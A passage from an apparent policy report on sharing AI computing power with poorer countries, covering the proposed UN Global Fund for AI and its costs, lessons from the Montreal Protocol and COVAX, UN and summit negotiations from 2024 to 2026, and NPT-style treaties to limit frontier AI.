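| Chips | The recipient | Not easily, but the supplier can refuse repairs, updates and replacements |
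| A model through an API | The developer | Yes, within hours |
| An open-weight model | The recipient | No, but the developer can keep later versions |
| A share of profits | The company, until it pays | Yes, unless the recipient holds shares or a binding contract |

A donor can increase, reduce or end cloud credits as needs change, which Dennis and colleagues count as an advantage. This flexibility is a risk for a hospital that depends on the credits.

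A shared cluster is safer if its users can move elsewhere. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends "portable workloads", meaning software that runs on more than one cluster, along with contracts that protect users' data and models.

Countries could also share a model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a "CERN for AI" that would train one jointly and license organisations to offer it in their own countries. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a similar body that could also buy existing systems and offer access in return for accepting limits on AI development. Either body could still cut off a licensed organisation that had no copy of the weights.

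Companies can easily promise to share profits they haven't yet made. The Windfall Clause proposes that AI companies commit in advance to giving away part of any profits above a very high threshold. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. In 2025 it dropped the cap and instead gave the nonprofit about a quarter of the company's shares. Shares are harder to take back than a promise, but the nonprofit still decides who benefits from them.

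### Why anyone would share

Dennis and colleagues identify three motives for sharing: supporting economic growth in poorer countries, helping those countries shape their own technology, and advancing the donor's foreign policy. A government motivated by foreign policy may prefer to give cloud credits from its own companies, because the credits win customers for those companies and help maintain close ties with the recipient. A recipient that cares most about independence would prefer chips or open-weight models.

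There is also a moral case. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. It contrasts obstetric forceps with the three-point seat belt. The Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, kept their forceps secret for more than three generations while women and babies died in difficult births. Volvo let other carmakers use its seat belt without paying royalties, and it spread around the world.

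Five arguments for sharing computing power and money are based on human rights, the duty to do good, the luck of where people are born, the shared knowledge behind every invention, and injustice in the world economy. The human rights argument is strongest when technology is the best way to meet an urgent need, but it weakens once people's basic needs are met. It could justify paying for diagnostic software in a Congolese clinic, but hardly a research cluster in Brazil. The argument from shared knowledge applies more widely, because people in many countries contributed to the science and writing that AI companies use.

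### The proposed Global Fund for AI

The main UN proposal is in Secretary-General António Guterres's report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). It aims to "put a floor under the AI divide" by giving every country a minimum of skills, compute, data and models, along with a national strategy. In 2024, 59% of UN members and 84% of the least developed countries had no such strategy.

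The report sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" (tier 0) to "AI developers" (tier 4). The fund would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and take two to four years to move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1. In tier 1 countries, universities or government bodies have basic computing equipment and try out AI in fields such as health and farming. Donors, UN bodies and recipients' representatives would sit on a steering committee, and independent experts would assess the projects.

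All contributions would be voluntary, with most of the money coming from governments and charitable foundations. The report also suggests that technology platforms donate 0.01 to 0.05% of the value of their transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $3 billion in one year would take $6 trillion of transactions, about what the world's shoppers spend online in a year. The report's model for this is a charge on airline tickets, which took almost two decades to raise more than $2.5 billion for the global health agency Unitaid.

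Another idea is to sell bonds backed by governments' legally binding promises to pay over 10 to 20 years. Vaccine bonds of this kind nearly doubled the funding of Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, in the first five years of their use. The report considers such bonds suitable for data centres. They would suit buildings and power lines better than chips, because donors would still be paying for the chips long after they became obsolete.

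In February 2026 Guterres set the fund's target at $3 billion, which he called less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to Global Issues' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). In July he told a conference in Shanghai that he would soon present recommendations for the fund. Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reports that he asked governments to support it, but mentions no pledges. By July more than 20 countries had nominated training centres for a related UN network, which costs them much less than contributing to the fund. The South Centre was still calling that month for the "proposed" fund to be set up.

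Canada's development research agency has committed $10 million to a compute network it is developing with Britain, according to Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025). In November 2026, participants at a summit in Barbados proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

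### What $3 billion would buy

Colossus 2 cost roughly $65,000 per chip, including the building and equipment around it. Suppose the fund paid the same price and kept a fifth of its money for four years of electricity, staff and repairs. It would then have $2.4 billion to spend on hardware.

| Buyer | Chips | Share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fund with $1 billion | 12,000 | 2% |
| Fund with $3 billion | 37,000 | 7% |
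| One country's share (half of the $3 billion spent on compute for 92 countries) | 200 | 0.04% |
| Colossus 2 | 550,000 | 100% |

The second-to-last case is the most realistic, because the fund must also pay for skills and data. The 92 countries are those the UN classifies as least developed, landlocked developing or small island states. At the same price, Canada's $10 million would buy about 150 chips and leave no money to run them.

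Two hundred chips would still be useful to a small country. Twenty of them could run one copy of a model as large as Kimi K3, so half the chips could run five copies for ministries and hospitals. Adapting a smaller model to a local language or task might take eight chips for a week, so the other half could handle 12 such projects at a time, or about 600 a year, if the country had enough engineers and datasets. The country could also use that half to test foreign models in local languages before a ministry bought one.

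They could not train a frontier model. California's threshold for one is 10^26 operations. Each Colossus 2 chip does the work of about two H100s, or roughly 2 × 10^15 operations a second at full speed, and training typically achieves around 40% of that. The time needed is:

10^26 ÷ (200 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 6.25 × 10^8 seconds, or about 20 years

If all 37,000 chips were in one place, they could train a model above the threshold in about six weeks, so the fund could in principle pay for one. But Colossus 2 could do the same run in under three days, and developers also need compute for the many experiments before a final run. Training the model would leave the fund with nothing for its actual purpose, and the model would soon be out of date.

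### India's subsidy and Africa's promised fund

India has got far more from a similar sum by subsidising chip rental. A little under half of the IndiaAI Mission's $1.25 billion budget is for compute. Private cloud companies own the mission's 34,381 chips, and the government pays up to 40% of the rent for approved users such as start-ups and universities. Many of the chips are less powerful than those in Colossus 2, but the scheme has almost as many as a $3 billion fund could buy outright.

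India's scheme works because the country has cloud companies willing to invest and users who can pay the rest of the bill. Most countries the UN fund is meant for have few such companies or users. The Indian government remains partly dependent on the cloud companies, although they operate under Indian law.

At a summit in Rwanda in April 2025, African leaders resolved to set up a $60 billion AI fund for the continent, 20 times the UN target. The United Nations report warns that several recent announcements of AI funds did not make clear where the money would come from. It adds that even if the African fund covered all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing from the funds announced so far.

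### Why sharing may fail

The simplest objection is that markets are already spreading AI, so sharing may be unnecessary. Dennis and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that moderate use of a leading model through an API cost about $18 a month, or 17% of average monthly income in Ethiopia. That is a serious barrier, but the price of a given level of AI ability has been falling fast. A fund would waste some of its money if it paid for access that would soon be cheap anyway.

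Security is a harder problem, because shared compute could help someone develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and more developers at the frontier could mean more pressure to cut corners on safety. A national pool of 200 chips adds little to that pressure, because training a frontier model on it would take so long. It could help someone strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, but so could a few rented chips. The risk is much greater if donors share the most capable models themselves.

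Donors could monitor how recipients use the chips, or build controls into the hardware. But a country that must let a foreign government inspect its computing gains less independence than the donor may claim. Sharing can also become coercive if a powerful state restricts a technology that would otherwise spread through trade, then offers to relax the restriction in return for concessions.

Donors may also fail to pay. Rich countries have long had a UN target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid, but in 2023 only five of the 31 countries that the OECD tracks exceeded it. Rich countries also promised $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020 and reached that amount two years late. If a donor makes a four-year pledge but stops paying after the first year, the recipient could have to dismiss engineers it hired because of the pledge.

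Companies that give credits or equipment have their own interests. The UN report suggests that they could offer services cheaply in exchange for access to new markets and skilled workers. The Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI modalities resolution count* argues that any voluntary fund needs safeguards against conflicts of interest. One safeguard would be to stop a cloud company from voting on projects that would use its own cloud.

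### A fund that worked and one that was late

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed countries to phasing out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. China and India stayed out until richer countries agreed in 1990 to pay developing countries' extra costs through a Multilateral Fund. When a refrigerator factory switched to a safer chemical, for example, the fund could pay for the new equipment. Rich countries have since contributed more than $4 billion. By 2010, developing countries had almost entirely stopped using CFCs, the best-known of these chemicals. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

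Two features of this fund would suit one for AI. Rich countries contribute according to a fixed scale, which makes its income more predictable than voluntary gifts would. Developing countries also hold seven of the 14 seats on its executive committee, and a contested decision needs a majority among both rich and developing countries. Sharing control this way would make it harder for an AI fund to favour its donors' companies.

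The donors' motive is harder to reproduce. CFCs from an Indian refrigerator damaged the ozone layer over Europe too, so donors were protecting themselves. A Kenyan clinic without AI does no comparable harm to Germany. The closest parallel is probably cyber defence, because an attack that starts in one country's unprotected systems can spread to others. The costs also differ, because a factory switches chemicals only once, while a country has to replace its AI chips every few years.

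COVAX, set up in 2020 by Gavi, the World Health Organization and the vaccine research coalition CEPI, was meant to give every country fair access to COVID-19 vaccines. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered less than half. Rich countries had bought most of the early supply directly from manufacturers before COVAX had enough cash to compete. COVAX also relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, and India halted most vaccine exports in March 2021 when its own epidemic worsened.

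Many donated doses later arrived close to their expiry dates. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses, mostly for this reason. COVAX eventually delivered nearly two billion doses, and Gavi credits it with preventing at least 2.7 million deaths in lower-income countries. Its main failure was that its doses arrived after the richest buyers had been served.

AI chips are also scarce, and the largest technology companies order them far in advance. An AI fund would need its money before it placed orders. It would also need more than one supplier, which is difficult when Nvidia dominates the market and the US government can restrict exports. Donors could also give away old chips that cost more to run than they are worth, as happened with COVAX and expiring doses.

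Fabro Steibel, who heads a Brazilian technology institute, has proposed a "Gavi for AI". One group would manage the money, another would decide what to buy, and a third would decide how to share what was bought. Gavi buys more than a third of the world's vaccines, according to Steibel, which gives it bargaining power. A buyer of 37,000 chips would have much less influence over Nvidia, because one site in Memphis has 15 times as many. Pooled buying might work better for cloud services, where several companies compete for customers.

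### Whether compute is the right thing to share

Critics of compute sharing argue that it pays for the wrong thing, because chips are little use without reliable power, engineers and good data. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* says the UN scientific panel reached a similar view in November 2026, finding that compute, models and training numbers "tell only part of the story". Even in India, the head of the software industry association complains that government data sits in separate departments and is often of poor quality, according to Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution* (2026).

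The objection about electricity is weaker for a small national cluster than for a whole economy. Two hundred chips would need about 400 kilowatts including cooling, which one large diesel generator could supply during a power cut. The cluster's intended users may still be without power, but that is a reason to spend more on the grid whether or not the country gets chips.

The objection about skills is more serious, because idle chips are expensive. On the assumptions above, each chip costs about $81,000 to buy and run for four years, or $2.32 an hour if it is always busy. If a shortage of trained people means it is busy only a fifth of the time, each useful hour costs $11.60. The same money could pay for teachers, or for renting computing power only when it is needed.

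One objection to training people without giving them computers is that it leaves a country just as dependent on foreign suppliers. The country may also lose the people it trains. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2022 only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India had stayed there. A Kenyan engineer who has learned to adapt models but has nothing to run them on has a good reason to move to London. If the engineer stays and rents American computing power, the US government can still stop the work with a single order.

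Both sides are right about different stages. A country with few engineers would do best to start by training people and renting computing power. The UN report recommends something similar for the two lowest tiers, a small amount of local compute supplemented by the cloud. Once local users are making full use of the rented chips, it makes sense to buy some for services the country can't do without. A fund that pays only for the first stage would improve the country's engineering skills but leave it dependent on the same foreign suppliers.

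## What outside states demand in AI negotiations

Since 2024, developing countries have asked for help with AI in successive UN negotiations, and governments have repeatedly agreed that they should get it. Yet the proposed Global Fund still has no reported pledges, largely because UN procedure lets a government support a request at one stage and decline to pay for it later.

### How a demand becomes an outcome

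A state must first get its demand onto an agenda. Any UN member can propose a resolution in the General Assembly, and the host of a summit largely sets its agenda. Small states then look for allies, often in a standing bloc. The largest is the G77, a group of about 130 developing countries that usually negotiates together with China. Its members hold roughly two-thirds of the Assembly's votes, so they could pass almost any resolution if they voted together.

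The sponsor, or a pair of ambassadors acting for the Assembly's president, then circulates a draft and revises it over several rounds of comments. Demands usually get weaker at this stage. A duty to provide funds may become an invitation to consider voluntary contributions, because the sponsor wants the rich countries to support the text.

The UN General Assembly adopts most resolutions by consensus, meaning no member asks for a vote. Consensus makes a text look strong, but it gives reluctant governments a lot of influence over the wording. A vote needs only a majority and shows who disagrees. Either way, a resolution of this kind is a recommendation and can't require a company in California to do anything.

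The last demand is for money. The UN can pay for something from its regular budget, to which every member must contribute, or from donations. A $3 billion AI fund would use up most of the regular budget, which is only about $3.5 billion a year, so the fund would have to rely on donations.

### Capacity-building from 2024 to 2026

Capacity-building means help with the skills, institutions and infrastructure a country needs to use and govern AI. It reached the UN's agenda with the support of both superpowers. In March 2024 the United States sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI (78/265), which was mainly about safe and trustworthy systems but also encouraged help for developing countries. In July China sponsored one devoted to capacity-building (78/311). Each had more than 120 co-sponsors and was adopted by consensus, but neither set a funding amount or a deadline. Washington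 and Beijing were competing for the goodwill of developing countries, which probably helped get the subject discussed.

In September 2024 governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, as part of the broader Pact for the Future. The Pact nearly lost its consensus when Russia proposed a late amendment against interference in countries' domestic affairs. The Republic of Congo, speaking for the African states, asked the UN General Assembly not to consider the amendment. The motion passed by 143 votes to seven, with 15 abstentions, and African countries helped to save the text by voting together.

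In the Compact, governments promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it. An advisory body that Secretary-General António Guterres set up in 2023 had recommended both, as IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance* notes. The body had also recommended a global fund, but governments only asked Guterres to develop "innovative voluntary financing options". Two years later he told reporters that the Assembly had proposed the fund. In fact, he had proposed it to the Assembly, as Verum Signal's fact-check *UN Secretary-General Guterres Press Conference* (2026) points out.

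The UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025, creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses the evidence, and governments discuss it once a year at the Global Dialogue. The panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. IT-Online reports that they came from more than 2,600 candidates and that the co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

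The resolution gives the Dialogue seven themes, including capacity-building. According to the UN's *FAQ*, the Dialogue "is not a negotiating forum", and each session ends with a summary by its two co-chairs. The UN reasons that countries can take part on an equal footing when they don't have to defend a position line by line, but this also means that no government has to concede anything.

At the first Dialogue, in July 2026, the co-chairs described investment, cooperation and access to technology as "essential" for closing the gaps between countries. They also noted agreement that countries need capacity as well as access. The distinction matters to a government that can rent a foreign model but can't test or adapt it. UN News (2025) had reported similar encouragement in a December 2025 UN text on digital development.

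Developing countries depended on donations even to get their participants to Geneva. The UN names four contributors: the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and the Slovak foreign ministry, the only government body among them.

### From 118 countries outside to 163 in the room

Developing countries have had more success with the demand to be included in AI negotiations. In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), Guterres's advisory body examined seven important AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD's principles, statements by the G7 and G20, and the declaration from Britain's Bletchley summit. Only Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States had taken part in all seven, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had taken part in none.

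Delegations from 163 countries attended the Dialogue in Geneva. If all of them were UN members, only 30 members were absent, so at least 88 of the 118 must have attended. Guterres gave a higher figure, saying that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in any discussion on AI (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026).

At least a few of the 111 newcomers must have already signed something about AI. In February 2026, 86 countries had endorsed a declaration at an AI summit in New Delhi, and adding 111 more would make 197, four more than the UN has members. The figure makes more sense as a count of countries that the earlier, smaller initiatives had left out.

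The comparison between 118 and 163 also has limits. The seven initiatives mostly produced agreed principles, though in one of them the Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation, drafted a treaty. A country that joined an initiative could influence its text, while a country in Geneva could make a speech that the co-chairs might reflect in their summary. The most important absentee was the United States. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) calls its absence an important political signal, since American policy influences many smaller countries.

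Still, the change has practical benefits for a country like Fiji. A ministry with no AI specialists learns a lot from meeting people who do this work elsewhere, and it can find allies before anyone starts drafting.

### What governments put first, and what everyone else did

Before the Dialogue, the organisers asked governments, companies, campaigners, academics and individuals what it should discuss. They held regional, thematic and online meetings from January 2026 and collected written answers online until 30 April. They received 1,532 submissions. More than half came from Asia and Africa, according to Aneja and Gupta, and civil society groups sent more than any other kind of respondent.

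IT-Online reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This seems to confirm the common view that officials from poorer countries want growth while campaigners and experts worry about danger.

The form, as the submission from the OECD (2026) shows, listed the seven themes from resolution 79/325 and asked respondents to choose up to four that reflected their "priorities for urgent action and active engagement by your entity". Respondents could choose both capacity-building and safety, and many may have done so, which is a reason to read their choices more cautiously.

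A ranking without the counts doesn't show how close the options were. If 80 out of 100 governments ticked capacity-building, for example, it would rank above safety whether 78 governments ticked safety or only 20 did.

The question also asked what respondents themselves would work on. A safety institute would naturally tick safety. A health ministry that needs trained staff could tick capacity-building because it can do something about training, even if it considers a dangerous model the bigger problem.

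The respondents were also not a representative sample. Anyone could answer, so the results reflect who heard about the form and had time to fill it in. Even if every UN member had sent one submission, governments would have accounted for less than 13% of the total. Most UN members are developing countries, so a ranking that counts governments equally will tend to reflect developing countries' needs, and Germany's or Japan's answers might look quite different.

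Some campaigners wanted the same things as the governments. GSA (2026), an alliance of civil society groups from developing countries, asked the Dialogue to find ways to finance capacity-building, track the money and draw up a plan for each country to follow. The consultation is good evidence that many governments care about capacity-building, but weak evidence that they care little about safety.

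Capacity-building and safety also overlap. A country needs trained people and computers to check whether a foreign medical model gives dangerous advice in its own language. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) cites a World Bank count of 500 computer security incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income countries. Funding another team in a low-income country would count as both capacity-building and safety.

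### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Outside the UN, governments have negotiated over AI at a series of summits, each with a different host and emphasis.

| Summit | Main emphasis | Endorsed its main text | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Risks from frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | 27 countries and the EU | Signed |
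| Paris, February 2025 | Wider access, public benefit and sustainability | About 60 countries and organisations | Refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Development, access and economic impact | 86 countries and two organisations | Signed |

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments warned that the most capable models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda signed it, so concern about safety wasn't limited to rich countries. But the declaration contained little about development. Resilience Intel (2023) quotes its reference to approaches that "could help developing countries strengthen AI capacity building", and observes that the text didn't clearly state that all countries should develop advanced AI.

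The New Delhi summit focused mainly on development. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes voluntary principles under seven headings, which the Indian hosts called "chakras". Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that the declaration contained no concrete commitments. The declaration mentioned several voluntary initiatives, including one to pool AI research capabilities across borders.

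India held the declaration back for a day to collect more signatures, eNCA reports, and Telangana Today later counted 91 countries and organisations as signatories. The United States supported the declaration, although the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, had said the day before its release that the country "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, told Dawn that the declaration amounted to "another round of generic voluntary promises".

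The change since Bletchley is only partly a victory for developing countries. India used its position as host to put development first, but the most powerful government in the debate was pushing the agenda in the same direction. The Trump administration had its own reasons for wanting less talk of safety rules. A declaration that asked American companies to share computing power would have been a much harder test of India's influence.

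The Bletchley declaration was not binding either, but it led to a scientific report on AI safety and encouraged several governments to set up institutes that test models. New Delhi's declaration could lead to something similar for development, such as a shared research network, if governments put staff and money into it. The emphasis will change with the next host, Switzerland, which is planning a summit in Geneva for June 2027 on "Bridging Innovation and Trust".

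### Seven positions in September 2026

The speeches at the UN in September 2026, which Jahangir and Hendrix collected, show how much outside states disagree about what they want.

| Country | What it asked for | Attitude to global rules |
|---|---|---|
| Türkiye | A UN convention on AI | Wants a treaty, and soon |
| Barbados | A chance for every state to shape the rules | In favour |
| South Africa | An African role in writing the rules, and more processing of minerals in Africa | In favour, with conditions |
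| DR Congo | A capacity-building fund and a stronger UN Dialogue | In favour, with conditions |
| India | The right of each country to build its own models | Puts national choice first |
| Nigeria | Freedom to use AI for health, schools and farming | Wary of rules based on fear |
| Argentina | Tax incentives, and limited liability for companies that use AI agents | Against regulating in advance |

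These requests come from different fears. Barbados's most closely reflects a fear of domination, those of the Democratic Republic of Congo and South Africa a fear of exploitation, and Nigeria's a fear of missing the benefits. A country can have more than one of these fears. Dunya News reports that the Congolese foreign minister also objected to simply receiving standards that developing countries had not properly helped to create.

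Argentina's president, Javier Milei, disagrees with most of the others on principle. He argued that government control over AI gives some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". His government and Türkiye's hold incompatible positions on a treaty. Türkiye, a member of NATO and the OECD but not the G77, might not be counted as part of the Global South, but Argentina and Barbados are both in the G77 and disagree almost as much.

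Outside states don't vote together either. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the members of the scientific panel by 117 votes to two. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about 70 countries didn't vote. Most of those absences probably had nothing to do with AI, since small missions miss many votes and some countries lose their vote when they fall behind on UN dues. Even so, the bloc can't count on all its members to vote, though together they could in theory pass any resolution.

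The richer outside states differ in what they want. Japan's prime minister, Takaichi Sanae, pointed to the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of principles and a code of conduct that Japan launched with other governments in 2023. Because Japan helped write these existing rules, it has less reason to start again at the UN. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, proposed a "Global AI Hub" so that no country would miss out on AI's basic benefits. His proposal is closer to what the Congolese are asking for.

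These disagreements help explain why capacity-building appears in every text. The Democratic Republic of Congo wants it, Nigeria and India have no reason to object, and even Argentina can accept training help if it comes without regulation. A treaty would split the group immediately. So would a detailed plan for capacity-building, because governments would have to agree on who pays and which countries get the money first.

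### What the Bridgetown summit decided

On 23 November 2026 Barbados and the UN held a one-day summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. It gave a small state a chance to set the agenda on a subject that richer countries had dominated at the Bletchley summit. More than 250 representatives of governments, companies, safety institutes and other groups took part, according to Xinhua's Chinese service.

The organisers had said in advance that governments would not negotiate an outcome, so the summit could not bind anyone. It produced the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. A second request was for UN members to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework".

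Guterres said the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models, with support so that every country could apply them. A few days earlier, his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said that countries could use it to build their own safety systems and that it would be neither a treaty nor regulation. Xinhua reports that Guterres wanted it ready within a year, with independent and credible oversight.

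The next day Guterres told the Security Council that the companies that build AI must be held accountable, and compared them with the makers of aircraft and medicines. But he spoke of "working toward" a framework, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Bridgetown had not created one or opened formal talks. Governments would have to do that, most likely through another Assembly resolution. Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

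Mia Mottley, the Barbadian prime minister, went further than the summit. According to allAfrica, she agreed that AI companies should pay for the damage if their agents hack a Barbadian bank. She also supported giving her government an emergency "kill switch" for a company's models, and argued that a buyer's power to stop the service had to be "a condition of the sale".

Such a switch would be the reverse of the American order in June 2026, because it would let the customer's government end the service. It could help if a model in a Barbadian hospital began to behave dangerously. It would help much less with the hacked bank, since the agent might be running in another country for a customer who had never dealt with Barbados. Liability would cover that case better, but a Barbadian court would have to identify the company and collect damages from it.

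Barbados also has fewer than 300,000 people, so a company could refuse the condition and lose very little. French President Emmanuel Macron suggested in a video message to the summit that companies should have to accept a set of AI security principles before selling in a market. That threat is much more credible from the European Union than from one island. Caribbean governments have started to work together on AI, and their regional body, CARICOM, has agreed to set up a commission to advise on policy.

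### What the demands have changed

Agendas have changed the most. The prominence of capacity-building is the better evidence of developing countries' influence, because the rich countries that met at Bletchley gave capacity-building little attention when they set the agenda themselves. The growing number of speeches about AI at the UN is weak evidence.

Participation has widened too. The first Dialogue had co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia, and the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* announces that Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will chair the second, in New York in May 2027. Scientists from every region now write the assessment that governments discuss. Outside states could lose these gains if the important decisions move to forums such as the G20, where most of them have no seat of their own. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a single set of global principles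 and standards for AI.

The wording of agreements has improved in ways that may look trivial but are useful. A Kenyan official can quote "capacity, not access alone" when a donor offers a year of free chatbot subscriptions. Aneja and Gupta think the UN's language is still too favourable to the industry. They argue that it treats more AI as desirable in itself and a lack of AI as a deficit, and so leaves out who profits from its spread and whether it works in development projects at all. They also found little discussion in Geneva of which companies and governments were responsible for particular harms.

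Funding for AI capacity-building has barely changed. The UN's Partnerships Hub listed more than 350 commitments, announcements and initiatives around the first Dialogue, but all were voluntary, and the total doesn't separate funded programmes from statements of intent. No UN text requires any government to contribute to AI capacity-building.

These negotiations haven't placed any new binding duties on developers either. Aneja and Gupta want the Dialogue to produce mandatory disclosures and enforceable limits, but they acknowledge that it has no legal power to impose them. More practically, they suggest that it give governments tools to use at home, such as standard terms for buying AI, rules requiring developers to disclose information about their models, and systems for reporting incidents. A group of countries could adopt the same purchasing terms without waiting for US consent, although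 a company might still decide that their business wasn't worth meeting those terms.

Two years is a short time in diplomacy. The Montreal Protocol's ozone fund came three years after the protocol. The UN promised a scientific panel on AI in September 2024, and the panel published its first report in July 2026, which is quick for the UN. But a panel of unpaid experts and an annual two-day meeting cost governments very little. China and India secured the ozone fund by staying out of the protocol until they got it, whereas outside states have so far asked for AI funding without withholding anything that richer countries need.

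## Limits on frontier AI and the objection of gatekeeping

If richer countries decide to limit frontier AI, they will need help from countries outside the AI race, which could refuse. A treaty that slowed the development of the most powerful models, or required licenses for them, might protect everyone from accidents and misuse, but it could also make the current leaders' advantage permanent.

In September 2026, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the UN Security Council that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping," as Jahangir and Hendrix report. Gatekeeping means using safety or security rules to keep others from a technology one already has. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports that Dar wanted people to stay in control of how fast AI advances and what it becomes able to do. He objected to a few countries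 setting the pace while restrictions held everyone else back, not to limits themselves.

The suspicion is understandable, because some of the calls for a slowdown come from the leading AI companies. Hsiao's (2026) *AI researchers urge international safeguards* reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees and executives of these companies asked for an international framework that could deliberately slow frontier AI. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* records a more drastic demand from campaigners outside the companies. But Dunya News reports that President Trump has called concern about AI risks a "hoax", so a binding treaty looks distant, and states outside the AI race have some time to work out their terms.

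### Why a treaty would need outside states

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that a halt has to cover every country. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that regards superintelligence as an extinction risk. It estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped but let others carry on, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

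A few outside states control things that frontier AI depends on. Inspectors could track new chips most easily at the factories that make them, and those factories and their equipment are mostly in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Other states host data centres. The planned Abu Dhabi campus would have more than five times the power of Colossus 2, and inspectors would need the Emirates' permission to enter it.

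Almost any country could also become a haven for AI developers. Shipowners register vessels in Panama and Liberia partly for lighter taxes and rules, and an AI developer could move abroad for the same reason. It might not need very large computers. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall threefold every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^24 in a little over four years. Two hundred modern chips, roughly one small country's share of the proposed Global Fund, could train it in ten weeks. The developer would still need people who understood the newest methods, and Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills for such research.

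### The nuclear bargain

People who draft AI treaties often start from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties. For example, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention in proposing a moratorium on dangerous AI development.

| Promise | What it means | How well states have kept it |
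|---|---|---|
| Renunciation | States without nuclear weapons won't acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear powers won't help them | Mostly kept, though North Korea left and built a bomb |
| Inspection | States without the weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material | Mostly kept, though Iraq hid a weapons programme until 1991 |
| Peaceful access | Every member may use nuclear energy, and members share equipment and knowledge | Partly kept: about 30 countries have nuclear power, but suppliers restrict the most sensitive technology |
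| Disarmament | All members will negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament | Weakly kept: the world has about 12,000 warheads, down from 70,000 in 1986, but the nuclear powers are modernising theirs |

The treaty looks like a success on the first promise. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them now: the five recognised powers, North Korea, and India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined.

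Many members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty still think it is unfair. It recognises only states that tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear powers. China qualified because it first tested one in 1964, but India, which first tested in 1974, could join only by giving up its weapons. The five recognised powers don't have to accept the inspections that other members do. Their promise to disarm has no deadline, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

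Access to nuclear technology has depended on politics as well as good behaviour. In 2008, after lobbying by the United States, the Nuclear Suppliers Group of exporting countries exempted India from its rule against selling to states that don't accept full inspections. India could then buy reactors and fuel from abroad without joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, while countries that had given up the bomb decades earlier got no comparable reward. Pakistan sought the same exemption and didn't get it, although China has built reactors there.

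Dar's government has long experience of unequal rules about a dangerous technology. Pakistan's history also shows why other countries wanted such rules. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led its uranium enrichment work, ran a network that sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

### Where AI differs

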